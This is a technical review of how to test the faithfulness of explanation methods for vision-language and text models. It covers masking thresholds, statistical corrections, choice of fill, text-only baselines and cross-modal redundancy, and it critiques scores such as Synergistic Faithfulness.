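A flip is the natural threshold for claiming that the model would have answered differently. The ratio suits the weaker claim that the evidence made the answer much more likely. Neither threshold comes from a recognised standard or accounts for the effect of a random mask.

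The 0.75 mark is also much easier to reach with a long answer, because Δ<sub>c</sub> is a sum over tokens. A one-word answer with a starting probability of 0.98 must fall below 0.735. A 100-token answer reaches the mark if each token's probability falls from 0.900 to 0.897, a barely noticeable change that gives a sum of 0.33 and a ratio of 0.72.

Counting rises in log-probability as zero makes this worse, because random changes no longer cancel out. If each token's log-probability moves up or down at random with a standard deviation σ, the expected sum over T tokens is about 0.4Tσ. With 100 tokens, a σ of about 0.007 is enough for the expected sum to reach the threshold. MedFocus tries 15 masks per image (11 single regions and four groups), and only one has to cross the threshold.

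Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus far less often identified no region as important when models reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. They suggest that reasoning leads models to use anatomical evidence more consistently. That may be true, but summing over the many more tokens in a step-by-step answer could produce the same pattern by itself.

Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of length, but it dilutes the effect on an important word, and a model in training can exploit the average. When *Evidence-RL* rewarded the average margin over a model's written reasoning, the reasoning on counting questions shrank to 3.6 tokens on average. Its default version scores only the final answer, which avoids both problems. If the whole response has to be scored, comparing the summed effect with the sum for random boxes of equal size would show how much of it comes from length.

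A control would help calibrate the mark for short answers too. Xiong and colleagues' test with reflected boxes used direct answers, and the median answer probability was 0.70 with the control box hidden. If the model had initially given each answer a probability of at least 0.94, hiding the control box would have crossed the 0.75 mark in at least half of the images.

### One answer or many?

A claim about one answer to one photograph requires testing random masks on that photograph. Suppose masking the top-ranked 20% of patches lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.30. With 199 random masks of the same size and shape, the probability averages 0.82, but three of the masks lower it to 0.30 or less. The p-value is (1 + 3) / 200, or 0.02, the lift is 0.82 − 0.30, or 0.52, and the answer flips. Together these results support a strong claim about the masked patches.

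A low p-value alone does not show that an effect is large enough to count. A mask that lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.98 to 0.95 could lower it more than all 199 random masks of the same size do, giving a p-value of 0.005. The effect would be unusual for a mask of that size, but the answer's probability would still be high.

A claim about an explanation method needs to be tested on many questions, and the main uncertainty is whether other questions would give the same result. Yan and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples their questions 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average lift each time. For audio, the 95% interval runs from 0.055 to 0.086, which excludes zero, so the method finds influential seconds on average.

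Yet the lift was positive on only 75% of the audio questions. On the other 25%, hiding the top-ranked seconds hurt no more than hiding random ones, so the good average cannot support a high-confidence claim about any particular answer. Three random draws per question are also too few to test individual answers, since the lowest p-value they allow is 1/4.

The bootstrap should also resample independent units. For results about single sentences, Yan and colleagues resample sentences instead of questions. Sentences from the same response are probably correlated, so their confidence intervals are likely too narrow.

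Testing many claims at once, like trying many masked fractions, raises the risk that some pass by chance. The Holm correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Kadir and Sonntag apply it to their 12 sets of heads. With 20 random draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, which becomes 0.57 when multiplied by 12, so no set could pass however large its effect. With 250 draws, the lowest is 1/251, which becomes 0.048 and just passes. In the main masking test, they used 250 draws for two sets and 20 for the other ten, and only the two sets with 250 draws survived the correction.

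Basu and Chakraborty use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

Every result up to that point passes. They set α to 0.10. For BERT, they used 100 random sets per example, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/101. They usually used 500 examples, in which case at least 50 had to reach that p-value before any could pass.

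This probably explains why each method's share of individually significant explanations was either 0% or above 10%. On short film reviews, the share was 11.4% for LIME and 0% for the other three methods. On long reviews, it was 57.4% for gradients, 33.2% for attention and 0% for the other two. With these settings, no figure between 0% and 10% was possible. A method could have beaten every random set on 49 of the 500 examples and still scored 0%. For a single example to pass on its own, every example would need 4,999 random sets.

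## What should stand in place of the masked evidence?

A researcher who hides a racket in a photograph has to put something in its place. Suppose a black rectangle covers it and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.30. This drop alone doesn't show that the answer depended on the racket, because the model may have handled the picture badly if few of its training photographs contained black rectangles.

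Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how large the second effect can be. They blacked out small patches of photographs and tested them on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, which slides small filters across the picture. ResNet-50 labelled a masked photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of an image was black, the labels had little to do with the part still visible.

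Blacking out patches can make a perturbation check useless. Jain and colleagues masked the patches that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50. The predictions flipped about as fast when they used a map made for a different network, or a random map. A random control reveals the problem, because the real map performs no better. But it can't show whether the real map was any good, since the black squares themselves had already changed the predictions.

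VLMs are probably less fragile, because their encoders are usually vision transformers (ViTs), and blacking out patches did much less harm to the ViT that Jain and colleagues tested. But that ViT was a classifier, and a VLM that writes text could also treat a black rectangle as part of the scene.

### What each replacement does

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
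| Black, white or grey fill | All detail under the mask | The mask's outline | Hard edges and a flat shape |
| Mean colour | All detail under the mask | The outline, often fainter | A flat patch with softer edges |
| Blur | Fine detail | Colours and rough shapes | A patch that looks out of focus |
| Noise | Most detail, if strong enough | The outline, and traces of the picture if weak | A texture rare in photographs |
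| Dropping or blocking tokens | The patches themselves | A gap in the positions | No new pixels, but an incomplete sequence |
| Generative edit | The object, if the edit works | Shadows and other clues outside the edited area | Whatever the editor invents |

No flat colour is neutral. Even black, which is popular because values near zero seem uninformative to a model, can carry meaning. On an X-ray, for example, it represents air. When Jain and colleagues replaced black with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel, ResNet-50 went wrong in much the same way. The fill colour can also determine what an explanation highlights. LIME makes its maps by hiding patches, and when Jain and colleagues made maps for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top patches agreed barely more than those of random maps.

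Blur caused less of this bias, but it leaves some of the evidence visible. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it. *PRPO* (2026), which uses damaged images to train VLMs, likewise notes that heavy blur destroys fine detail but preserves the basic colour layout. If the answer stays the same after blurring, the model may have recognised the blurred object. This is more of a concern for a large racket than for small print, which blur makes unreadable.

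Weak noise can also leave much of the picture visible when a researcher adds it to the original pixels instead of replacing them. *PRPO* uses noise with a standard deviation of 189, which is very strong if pixel values run from 0 to 255.

Dropping tokens needs no fill. Once a ViT has given each patch a position, one can delete the tokens of the hidden patches and pass on the rest. Jain and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for missingness bias, their name for errors caused by the fill. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which ViTs still classify an image correctly with tokens dropped, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the blacked-out version. Those examples change both the network and the masking method, so they don't show which change helped. Jain and colleagues tested the two changes separately and found that a ViT with blacked-out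 patches already did much better than ResNet-50, and that dropping the tokens helped further.

They also trained a ViT with half of its patches missing, and it responded to dropped tokens much as the ordinary ViT did. This suggests that ViT classifiers handle missing patches well, but it is weaker evidence about VLMs, whose language models normally receive a complete image. Dropping tokens also has practical limits. Qwen2.5-VL merges patch features in groups of four, so one would have to drop whole groups, and users of closed models can't drop tokens at all. Blocking, which keeps a token in the sequence but stops the others from attending to it, at least preserves the sequence's length.

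Masked words need a replacement too. Yuan and colleagues blur image regions but replace question words with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. Padding can distort the results. In a small test on GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention explanations beat random words in 59.8% of comparisons when the other words were deleted, but in only 13.4% when they were replaced with padding. They attribute the drop to degenerate outputs. Their win rate counts a tie as a loss, so if the model gave the same output for any words, an explanation no worse than random would still score near zero.

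A generative edit produces the most natural picture. An image generator can paint court and sky where the racket was, and the result may look like any other photograph. But a generator fills a hole with whatever suits the surroundings, and what best suits the hand of a tennis player is a racket. Xiong and colleagues guard against this in chest X-rays by telling their editor, RadEdit, what should be absent. Someone still has to check that the object has gone and that nothing else relevant has changed. (Researchers also use such edits to test written explanations.)

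### Retraining and the mask's outline

Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so researchers could not drop patches from their inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images containing the fill, the fill is no longer unfamiliar input. If accuracy still drops, the missing pixels were informative.

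The paper concedes that the new model is not the one that the map explained. ROAR therefore can't support a claim about why a particular VLM gave a particular answer, even if retraining the VLM were feasible. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes the general dilemma that a perturbation test uses either inputs or a model that differ from those in actual use.

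Retraining also introduced a new problem, because the shape of the mask can itself reveal what the object is. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on the masks alone, as black-and-white shapes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images.

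They express this in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if nobody can tell from the filled image where the mask was. With a fixed fill colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask's shape is added to the left side. Accuracy then stays high after masking, so a good map gets a bad score.

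An ordinary VLM has not been trained on masks of this kind, so the leak is probably smaller, but the model may well recognise a silhouette. If someone blacks out a racket along its exact edge, a black oval with a handle remains in the player's hand, and the model may still answer "yes". The leak therefore makes necessary evidence look unnecessary, which is the opposite of the effect of the image's strangeness. Covering the whole rectangle around the racket hides the outline, but it also hides part of the hand and the background.

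Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask harder to detect. It sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also hidden, it solves for all of them together. This made the results much more consistent. With a fixed fill, the ranking of eight attribution methods from removing the most important pixels first had no correlation with the ranking from removing the least important first. With ROAD, the correlation was 0.58. ROAD also made retraining largely unnecessary, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

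*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing a map usually improves its ROAD score, although it adds no information about the model. ROAD also seems less suited to large masks, because averaging across them produces a smear that is itself easy to spot.

F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, is related to ROAR but takes less compute. According to Basu and Chakraborty, it fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs and then tests the explanation on the fine-tuned model. It still needs access to the model's weights and separate fine-tuning for each dataset, and the fine-tuned model may not rely on quite the same evidence as the original.

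Another way to make masked inputs less unusual is to hide less of them. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, explain CLIP-type models by masking many random sets of tokens. They argue that heavily masked images become unrecognisable, so they let each token stay visible with a probability p that the researcher can raise above one half. At p = 0.8, masks hide 20% of the tokens on average. For text, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, use "soft" scores that mask part of each word's internal vector in proportion to its importance. Both approaches make inputs less extreme, but neither shows what the model would have answered with the cited evidence fully removed.

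### One explanation, two verdicts

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the replacement matters for text. Their test keeps an explanation's top 20% of words and either deletes the other 80% or replaces them by infilling, which uses passages from other examples in the dataset after filtering out words that would give away the label. In e-SNLI, the model judges how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, while IMDB contains long film reviews.

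| Model and dataset | Explanation | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first row, the same explanations of the same model go from clearly better than chance to worse than chance, a gap of 44 percentage points. The second row is more troubling because, for this model and dataset, attention looks slightly better than gradients under deletion but is 41 points worse under infilling.

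These win rates already include a random control, because the random words go through the same deletion or infilling as the cited ones. Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest that such a control cancels only part of the effects of unnatural inputs, although they write that it cancels them. If a replacement interacts differently with the cited words than with random ones, subtracting an average does not remove the difference.

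The 44-point gap is an extreme case. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median gap for attention explanations was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. Deletion gave the higher figure in two thirds of these combinations, but for most models infilling gave the higher figure on long reviews, perhaps because little of what remains after deleting 80% of a long review reads like a review. It isn't clear which figure in the first row is closer to the truth, because deletion leaves a broken sentence and infilling can add words that point to a different answer.

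There seems to be no equivalent study of VLMs, but *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares replacements for a whole image. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on a corrupted image, copied in the text tokens' internal values from a run on the real image, and counted how often this restored the right answer.

| Replacement for the image | Recognition | Relations | Localisation |
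|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.7% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| White | 91.7% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Noise | 81.9% | 94.9% | 95.8% |

The paper concludes that recovery is robust to the choice of fill. That is fair for its purpose, although a ten-point difference on recognition is not trivial. Black and white give similar results throughout, while noise differs from both. *AnswerMap*'s occlusion result on TextVQA, where grey and blur changed almost the same share of answers, is closer to a perturbation check and also reassuring. But it covers only one method and one benchmark, and Basu and Chakraborty could easily have missed a 44-point difference in text if they had tested only Qwen 2.5.

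### Is a stronger signal a truer one?

Xiong and colleagues compared ways to replace image regions in MedFocus, their chest X-ray method. They blacked out each anatomical region or used RadEdit to paint healthy tissue over it, and they applied each change either within the region's exact outline or across the whole box around it. They scored the results by the overlap between the region MedFocus picked and a box drawn by experts, as a percentage of their combined area.

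| Area changed | Black fill | Healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| Whole box | 37.9 | 32.3 |

Blacking out the whole box worked best, and Xiong and colleagues describe this as a stronger attribution signal. They also tried painting in a different disease. On the subset of images where they did this, the overlap was 45.6 for black boxes, 41.1 for healthy tissue and 32.2 for the other disease.

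The score here is overlap with the expert's box, not the drop in the answer's probability, which a bigger or stranger mask can inflate. Xiong and colleagues kept only those images in which editing the expert's box with RadEdit flipped the model's answer and editing the background did not. Black boxes still matched the expert's boxes better than RadEdit did, even though RadEdit was used to select the images. This is decent evidence that black boxes are good at finding the right region in these images.

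The box helped only with black fill. One explanation is that the outline of a mask can leak information. A black patch in the shape of an enlarged heart still shows that the heart is enlarged, whereas a black rectangle does not. Xiong and colleagues prefer to explain the result by the box removing more of the context, and their figures are also consistent with that.

Finding the right region is also easier than measuring how much the answer depended on it. MedFocus chooses among 15 candidates, and it can choose correctly even if black fill exaggerates every drop, as long as the right region still ranks first. But a high-confidence claim about one answer relies on the size of the drop. Choosing black fill because it produces the largest drop would be the same mistake as choosing the masked fraction after seeing the results.

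### Using two replacements

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both of their replacements and treating any difference between the results as uncertainty. The same rule makes sense for images, provided the two replacements have different side effects. Black and white fills have nearly the same side effects, so agreement between them adds little support. A grey rectangle and a generative edit are a better pair. The rectangle removes all the masked evidence but looks unnatural. The edit avoids that problem but may leave some of the evidence in place.

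*Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), which tests whether VLMs use the internal "thought" tokens they produce while reasoning, adds a useful step. Before replacing the tokens with zeros or random values, it reinserts the original tokens using the same procedure to check that the procedure works. The equivalent check for an image is to cut out the racket, paste the same pixels back and confirm that the answer doesn't change.

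Suppose "yes" starts at 0.90, and each replacement has its own control that applies the same kind of change to an equal area elsewhere. The figures are invented.

| Photograph | Replacement | Racket hidden | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up | Grey rectangle | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Close-up | Painted-in background | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Match | Grey rectangle | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
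| Match | Painted-in background | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

For the close-up, the two replacements agree, so the claim that the answer needed the racket no longer depends on the quirks of either one. For the match, the average difference of 0.26 would describe neither result. It is more accurate to report "between 0.04 and 0.48, depending on the replacement", though the true effect could lie outside that range, because both replacements could err in the same direction. The next step is to look at the edited photograph. If the editor left the handle of the racket visible, the photograph needs a better edit. If the racket is completely gone, the model can probably answer from the court and the net, and the grey rectangle did damage that its control didn't reveal. Until someone establishes which explanation is right, the match does not support a high-confidence claim.

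## What if the model can answer from the text alone?

Suppose a photograph of a tennis match comes with the caption "She tosses the ball up to serve", and a user asks the model whether there is a tennis racket. The model answers "yes", and a heat map highlights the racket. A researcher then paints the racket out and runs the model again. It still answers "yes", because the caption alone is enough to infer a racket.

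In cross-modal redundancy, the image and the text each suffice for the answer. The perturbation check doesn't work in this case because hiding the right patches changes nothing. A map that correctly identifies the evidence in the image therefore fails the check just as badly as one that highlights an irrelevant region.

Ky and colleagues work through the extreme case of a model that is certain of its answer and can get it from either the image or the text. The probability stays at 1 however much of the image is masked, because the text is enough. The area under the deletion curve is therefore 1, the worst possible score, even for a perfect map. The insertion test restores the image piece by piece with the text already in place, so its curve also stays at 1, and every map, even a random one, gets the best possible score.

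### How often are the words enough?

Running the model without the image shows whether it can answer the question from the text alone, so it makes sense to do this before testing any heat map. If the original answer is almost as likely without the image, masking parts of the image is unlikely to separate a good map from a bad one.

The effect of removing the image varies widely. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive visual reasoning, *HumanVQA* (2026) compares models with people, and *SurgCheck* (2026) tests a fine-tuned model on questions about images of surgery.

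| Questions | Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% |
| *HumanVQA* | GPT-6-Luna | 88.4% | 54.3% |
| *SurgCheck*, surgical actions | LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 79.4% | 72.6% |

*MMGist* (2026) gives two reasons why models can do well without images. The wording of a question or its options may leave only one plausible answer, and some questions require only facts that a language model has already learned. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The layout of the options can also reveal the answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, while removing the images lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same benchmark by up to 60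 percentage points.

Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. This ratio isn't corrected for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 31% of its accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat both the frontier models and radiologists, which guessing can't explain.

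Standard training does little to prevent this, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. The training loss of the best model that ignores images exceeds the loss of the best model overall by exactly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly settles the answer, this is close to zero, and training barely favours a model that uses the image. Across the ten domains, including pathology and scanned documents, the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. A benchmark's average is therefore a poor guide to whether the text was enough to answer a particular question.

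### How to run the model without the image

The prompt should stay the same when the image is removed. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so testing with such a prompt would understate how much the model can do with the text alone.

A single correct answer without the image doesn't show that the text is enough, because the model may have guessed. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 522 tasks three times without the media. It passed 67 of them at least once but only four every time, and many of the passes were on questions with two possible answers. Measuring the probability the model assigns to its original answer avoids most of this noise.

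The test must also use the model whose answer is being explained, because another model may not have learned the same shortcuts. In the 2025 study *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, for example, a text-only model scored only 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning. Training it on the benchmark's own text added 13.6 points. On MMStar, which its designers curated to require vision, the model started from a similar score and gained only 5.4 points.

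Some models don't accept text alone. *HumanVQA* gives these models a plain grey image instead but, as noted earlier, a blank image is an unusual input. Ahmed and colleagues also use real but wrong images, some from the same domain and some from another. A wrong image from the same domain is a normal input, but someone has to check that it doesn't show what the question is about.

A large drop without the image doesn't always mean the image supplied the answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image is blank or wrong. After training, the models answered 3–18% of such inputs as if they had valid evidence, down from 45–88%. A model trained this way will abandon its original answer when the image is blank, even if the caption would have been enough.

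### Redundancy within the image

The same problem arises when two patches carry the same cue. If both players in the photograph hold rackets, hiding one leaves the other visible. The court and the net can also provide the same cue as a racket, as in the match photograph from the first section.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) show that much of the redundancy can lie within the image. They tested seven VLMs on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Without an image, accuracy fell to 50–57%, roughly chance. With three quarters of the image blacked out, it was still 76–81%. Their heading "Vision is not Needed" is too strong, because the models needed some of the image, though not much.

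They also hid or replaced the object in images that did contain it. The table shows how often four of the models said the object was there.

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Whole box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

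Blacking out the object along its outline leaves a silhouette, which probably explains part of the second column. But the models also said "yes" to most of the images in which a black box hid the silhouette. The words alone probably weren't responsible, since the models showed little preference for "yes" over "no" without an image. The surrounding scene is a better explanation, though some photographs may also have contained a second object of the same kind.

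Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, describe the general problem for image classifiers, where deleting one of several patches that carry similar evidence barely changes the output, so the test underestimates that patch's importance. Showing the model one patch on a blank background doesn't fully solve this, because the patch may only mean something in context.

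Their method runs the classifier on the real image, copies the internal values for one patch and its neighbours, and inserts them into a run on a blank image. The patch's score is the resulting probability of the original label. This gave the best deletion scores on all four classifiers they tested. But the score measures whether the patch's internal values are sufficient to produce the label, not whether they are necessary. By the middle layers, those values also include information from other patches. The method has not been shown to work on VLMs that generate text.

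A simpler remedy is to mask the suspected substitutes together. If the answer stays the same when either racket is masked alone but changes when both are masked, it depended on at least one of them being visible. It is hard to know which cues to group, though. Ten possible cues make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and larger groups require larger masks, which do more damage to the input overall.

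### Do image masking and text masking agree?

Ky and colleagues tested whether explanation methods rank the same when the image is masked as when the words are masked. They compared eight methods and a random baseline on three VLMs and three benchmarks. Each method ranked both the image patches and the words of the question. They calculated the insertion area minus the deletion area, first masking only patches and then only words, and ranked the methods by each result.

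They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of methods comes in the same order in both and −1 if every pair is reversed. Overall, tau was −0.06 (p = 0.92), so of the 36 pairs that nine methods form, the rankings agreed on 17 and disagreed on 19. Tau was 0.22 on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, and 0.50 on MMStar, but neither value was statistically significant.

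Ky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy. That may be part of the explanation, but a method could also be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, so the two rankings of methods should differ even without redundancy. Nine methods are also too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

Some of the underlying scores also look odd. For Qwen2.5-VL, every method scored between −0.005 and 0.008 under image masking on all three benchmarks, no better than random. Redundancy could cause this, but so could heat maps misaligned with the masked patches. For LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, the random baseline scored −0.63 under text masking. A fresh random order for each question should average about zero, because revealing a random 30% of the words is equivalent to hiding a random 70%. Reusing one random order on similarly worded questions might explain the result.

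### Synergistic Faithfulness

Ky and colleagues propose a score called Synergistic Faithfulness, which masks the image and the text both separately and together. Let f(I, T) be the probability of the original answer given image I and text T. I<sub>k</sub> and T<sub>k</sub> are the top fraction k of the patches and words, and ∅ is an input with everything hidden. At each value of k, the deletion and insertion scores are

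$$\text{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

$$\text{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \varnothing) - f(\varnothing, T_k) + f(\varnothing, \varnothing)$$

In words, the deletion score is the probability with both masked, minus the probability with only the image masked, minus the probability with only the text masked, plus the probability with nothing masked. The final score is the average of the areas under the two curves:

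$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k)\,dk + \int_0^1 \text{syn}_{\text{del}}(k)\,dk\right)$$

Each value of k takes six runs of the model, three for deletion and three for insertion. The full input and the empty input need one run each, so K values of k require 6K + 2 runs. With ten values, that is 62 runs per question, which took about 11 seconds.

The score is meant as a cheap substitute for the Shapley interaction index, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. For a patch i and a word j, the index asks how much the two add together beyond what each adds alone. It averages this over every set S of the other inputs:

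$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

Here n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the probability of the answer when only the inputs in S are visible. With about 2,000 patches and words, there are far too many sets to try. Ky and colleagues therefore calculated the index with eight groups as the inputs, which leaves only 256 sets. One group contained the top patches, another contained the top words, and the other six each contained a mix of the remaining patches and words.

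Across 200 questions, the rank correlation between their score and this simplified index was 0.92, and the score was about 24 times faster to compute. Some correlation is expected because the two measures share some calculations. The deletion score is the bracketed term when all six other groups are visible, and the insertion score is the same term when none are. Those two cases carry two sevenths of the weight in the simplified index. The correlation was also 0.90 for random maps, so it mostly shows that the score tracks how strongly the image and text interact, and it is not separate evidence that the score identifies faithful maps.

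The table gives the average scores. The last column is the advantage over random maps after a statistical adjustment for the model, benchmark and question.

| Method | Average score | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
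| GradCAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

The top three methods are all attention-based. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, designed specifically for VLMs, barely beat random. Ky and colleagues suggest that they mostly highlight eye-catching objects. In one of their examples, the question is about scarves, but both maps highlight a bright red mat.

Random maps score as high as 0.073 because every curve ends at the same point, with everything hidden or everything visible. A good map can only make the curve reach that point sooner. The standard deviation across questions was between 0.10 and 0.14, several times the best method's advantage, so the ranking doesn't show which map to trust for a single answer. The ranking also changes between benchmarks, with gradient-weighted rollout first on CVBench and MMStar but sixth on RePOPE.

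### When a correct map scores below a random one

Ky and colleagues present their score as a solution to redundancy, but it measures something else. Suppose a map correctly identifies the decisive evidence in both the image and the text, and a researcher hides it. The deletion formula then gives these results:

| Case | Both masked | Image masked | Text masked | Nothing masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
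| The answer needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Only the text suffices | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |

If either the image or the text is enough to answer the question, a correct map scores −1. If a map misses the evidence, all four probabilities stay at 1 and it scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which is higher than the correct map's score.

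The same thing happens over the whole range of k. Suppose the evidence is one patch and one word, and either is enough. A map that ranks these two inputs first has a final score close to −1. A random map averages about −1/3, because on average two thirds of the inputs have to be hidden before both are hidden. A map that ranks them last scores about 0, so the score reverses the correct order of the maps. If the answer needs both the patch and the word, the corresponding scores are 1, 1/3 and 0, and the order is right.

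Synergistic Faithfulness thus measures joint use, so a high score is good evidence that a map found patches and words that the model combined. But a low score doesn't show that the map is wrong, because the patches and words may have been redundant.

The "either suffices" case may be uncommon when the only text is a question, since the image alone doesn't tell the model what is being asked. It is more likely when the text includes a caption or a medical report. Multiple-choice options can have a similar effect. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, checks for this by removing the question but keeping the image and the options.

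### Separating the contributions of image and text

Another approach is to report what the image and the text each contribute, instead of combining everything into one score. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, do this with a method called Counterfactual Modality Attribution. It uses image and text generators to find a small edit of the input that changes a classifier's prediction. The method then scores the original prediction on four inputs: the edited pair, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and the original pair. If v(∅), v(I), v(T) and v(I,T) are the four scores, the contributions are

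$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing)$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing)$$

The third term, the interaction, is negative when the image and text together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, as happens when their evidence is redundant.

Keeping the interaction separate matters because conventional Shapley values split it equally between the image and the text. If both inputs are needed, the image, text and interaction terms are 0, 0 and 1, so each input gets 0.5. If either input suffices, the terms are 1, 1 and −1, and each input again gets 0.5. According to Hasić and colleagues, the earlier method MM-SHAP finds each input's contribution by adding up the Shapley values of its patches or words. An even split from such a method therefore can't show whether the model combined the two inputs or could have answered from either alone.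 InterSHAP, another earlier method, does separate the interaction.

In one of Hasić and colleagues' examples, a classifier predicts a collapsed lung although the accompanying report rules it out. The image accounts for 86.8% of the total contribution, the text for 12% and the interaction for 1.2%. Removing a tube-related feature from the image changes the prediction, which suggests that the classifier relies on a shortcut. The percentages are based on absolute values, so detecting redundancy requires the signed values.

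For classifiers trained to rely on either the image or the text, the method correctly identified which one they used on every input. It was also nearly perfect at flagging predictions that used planted shortcuts. But these shortcuts appeared in only 2% to 6% of inputs. The method flags cases that differ from the model's usual pattern, so it would miss a shortcut that the model uses all the time.

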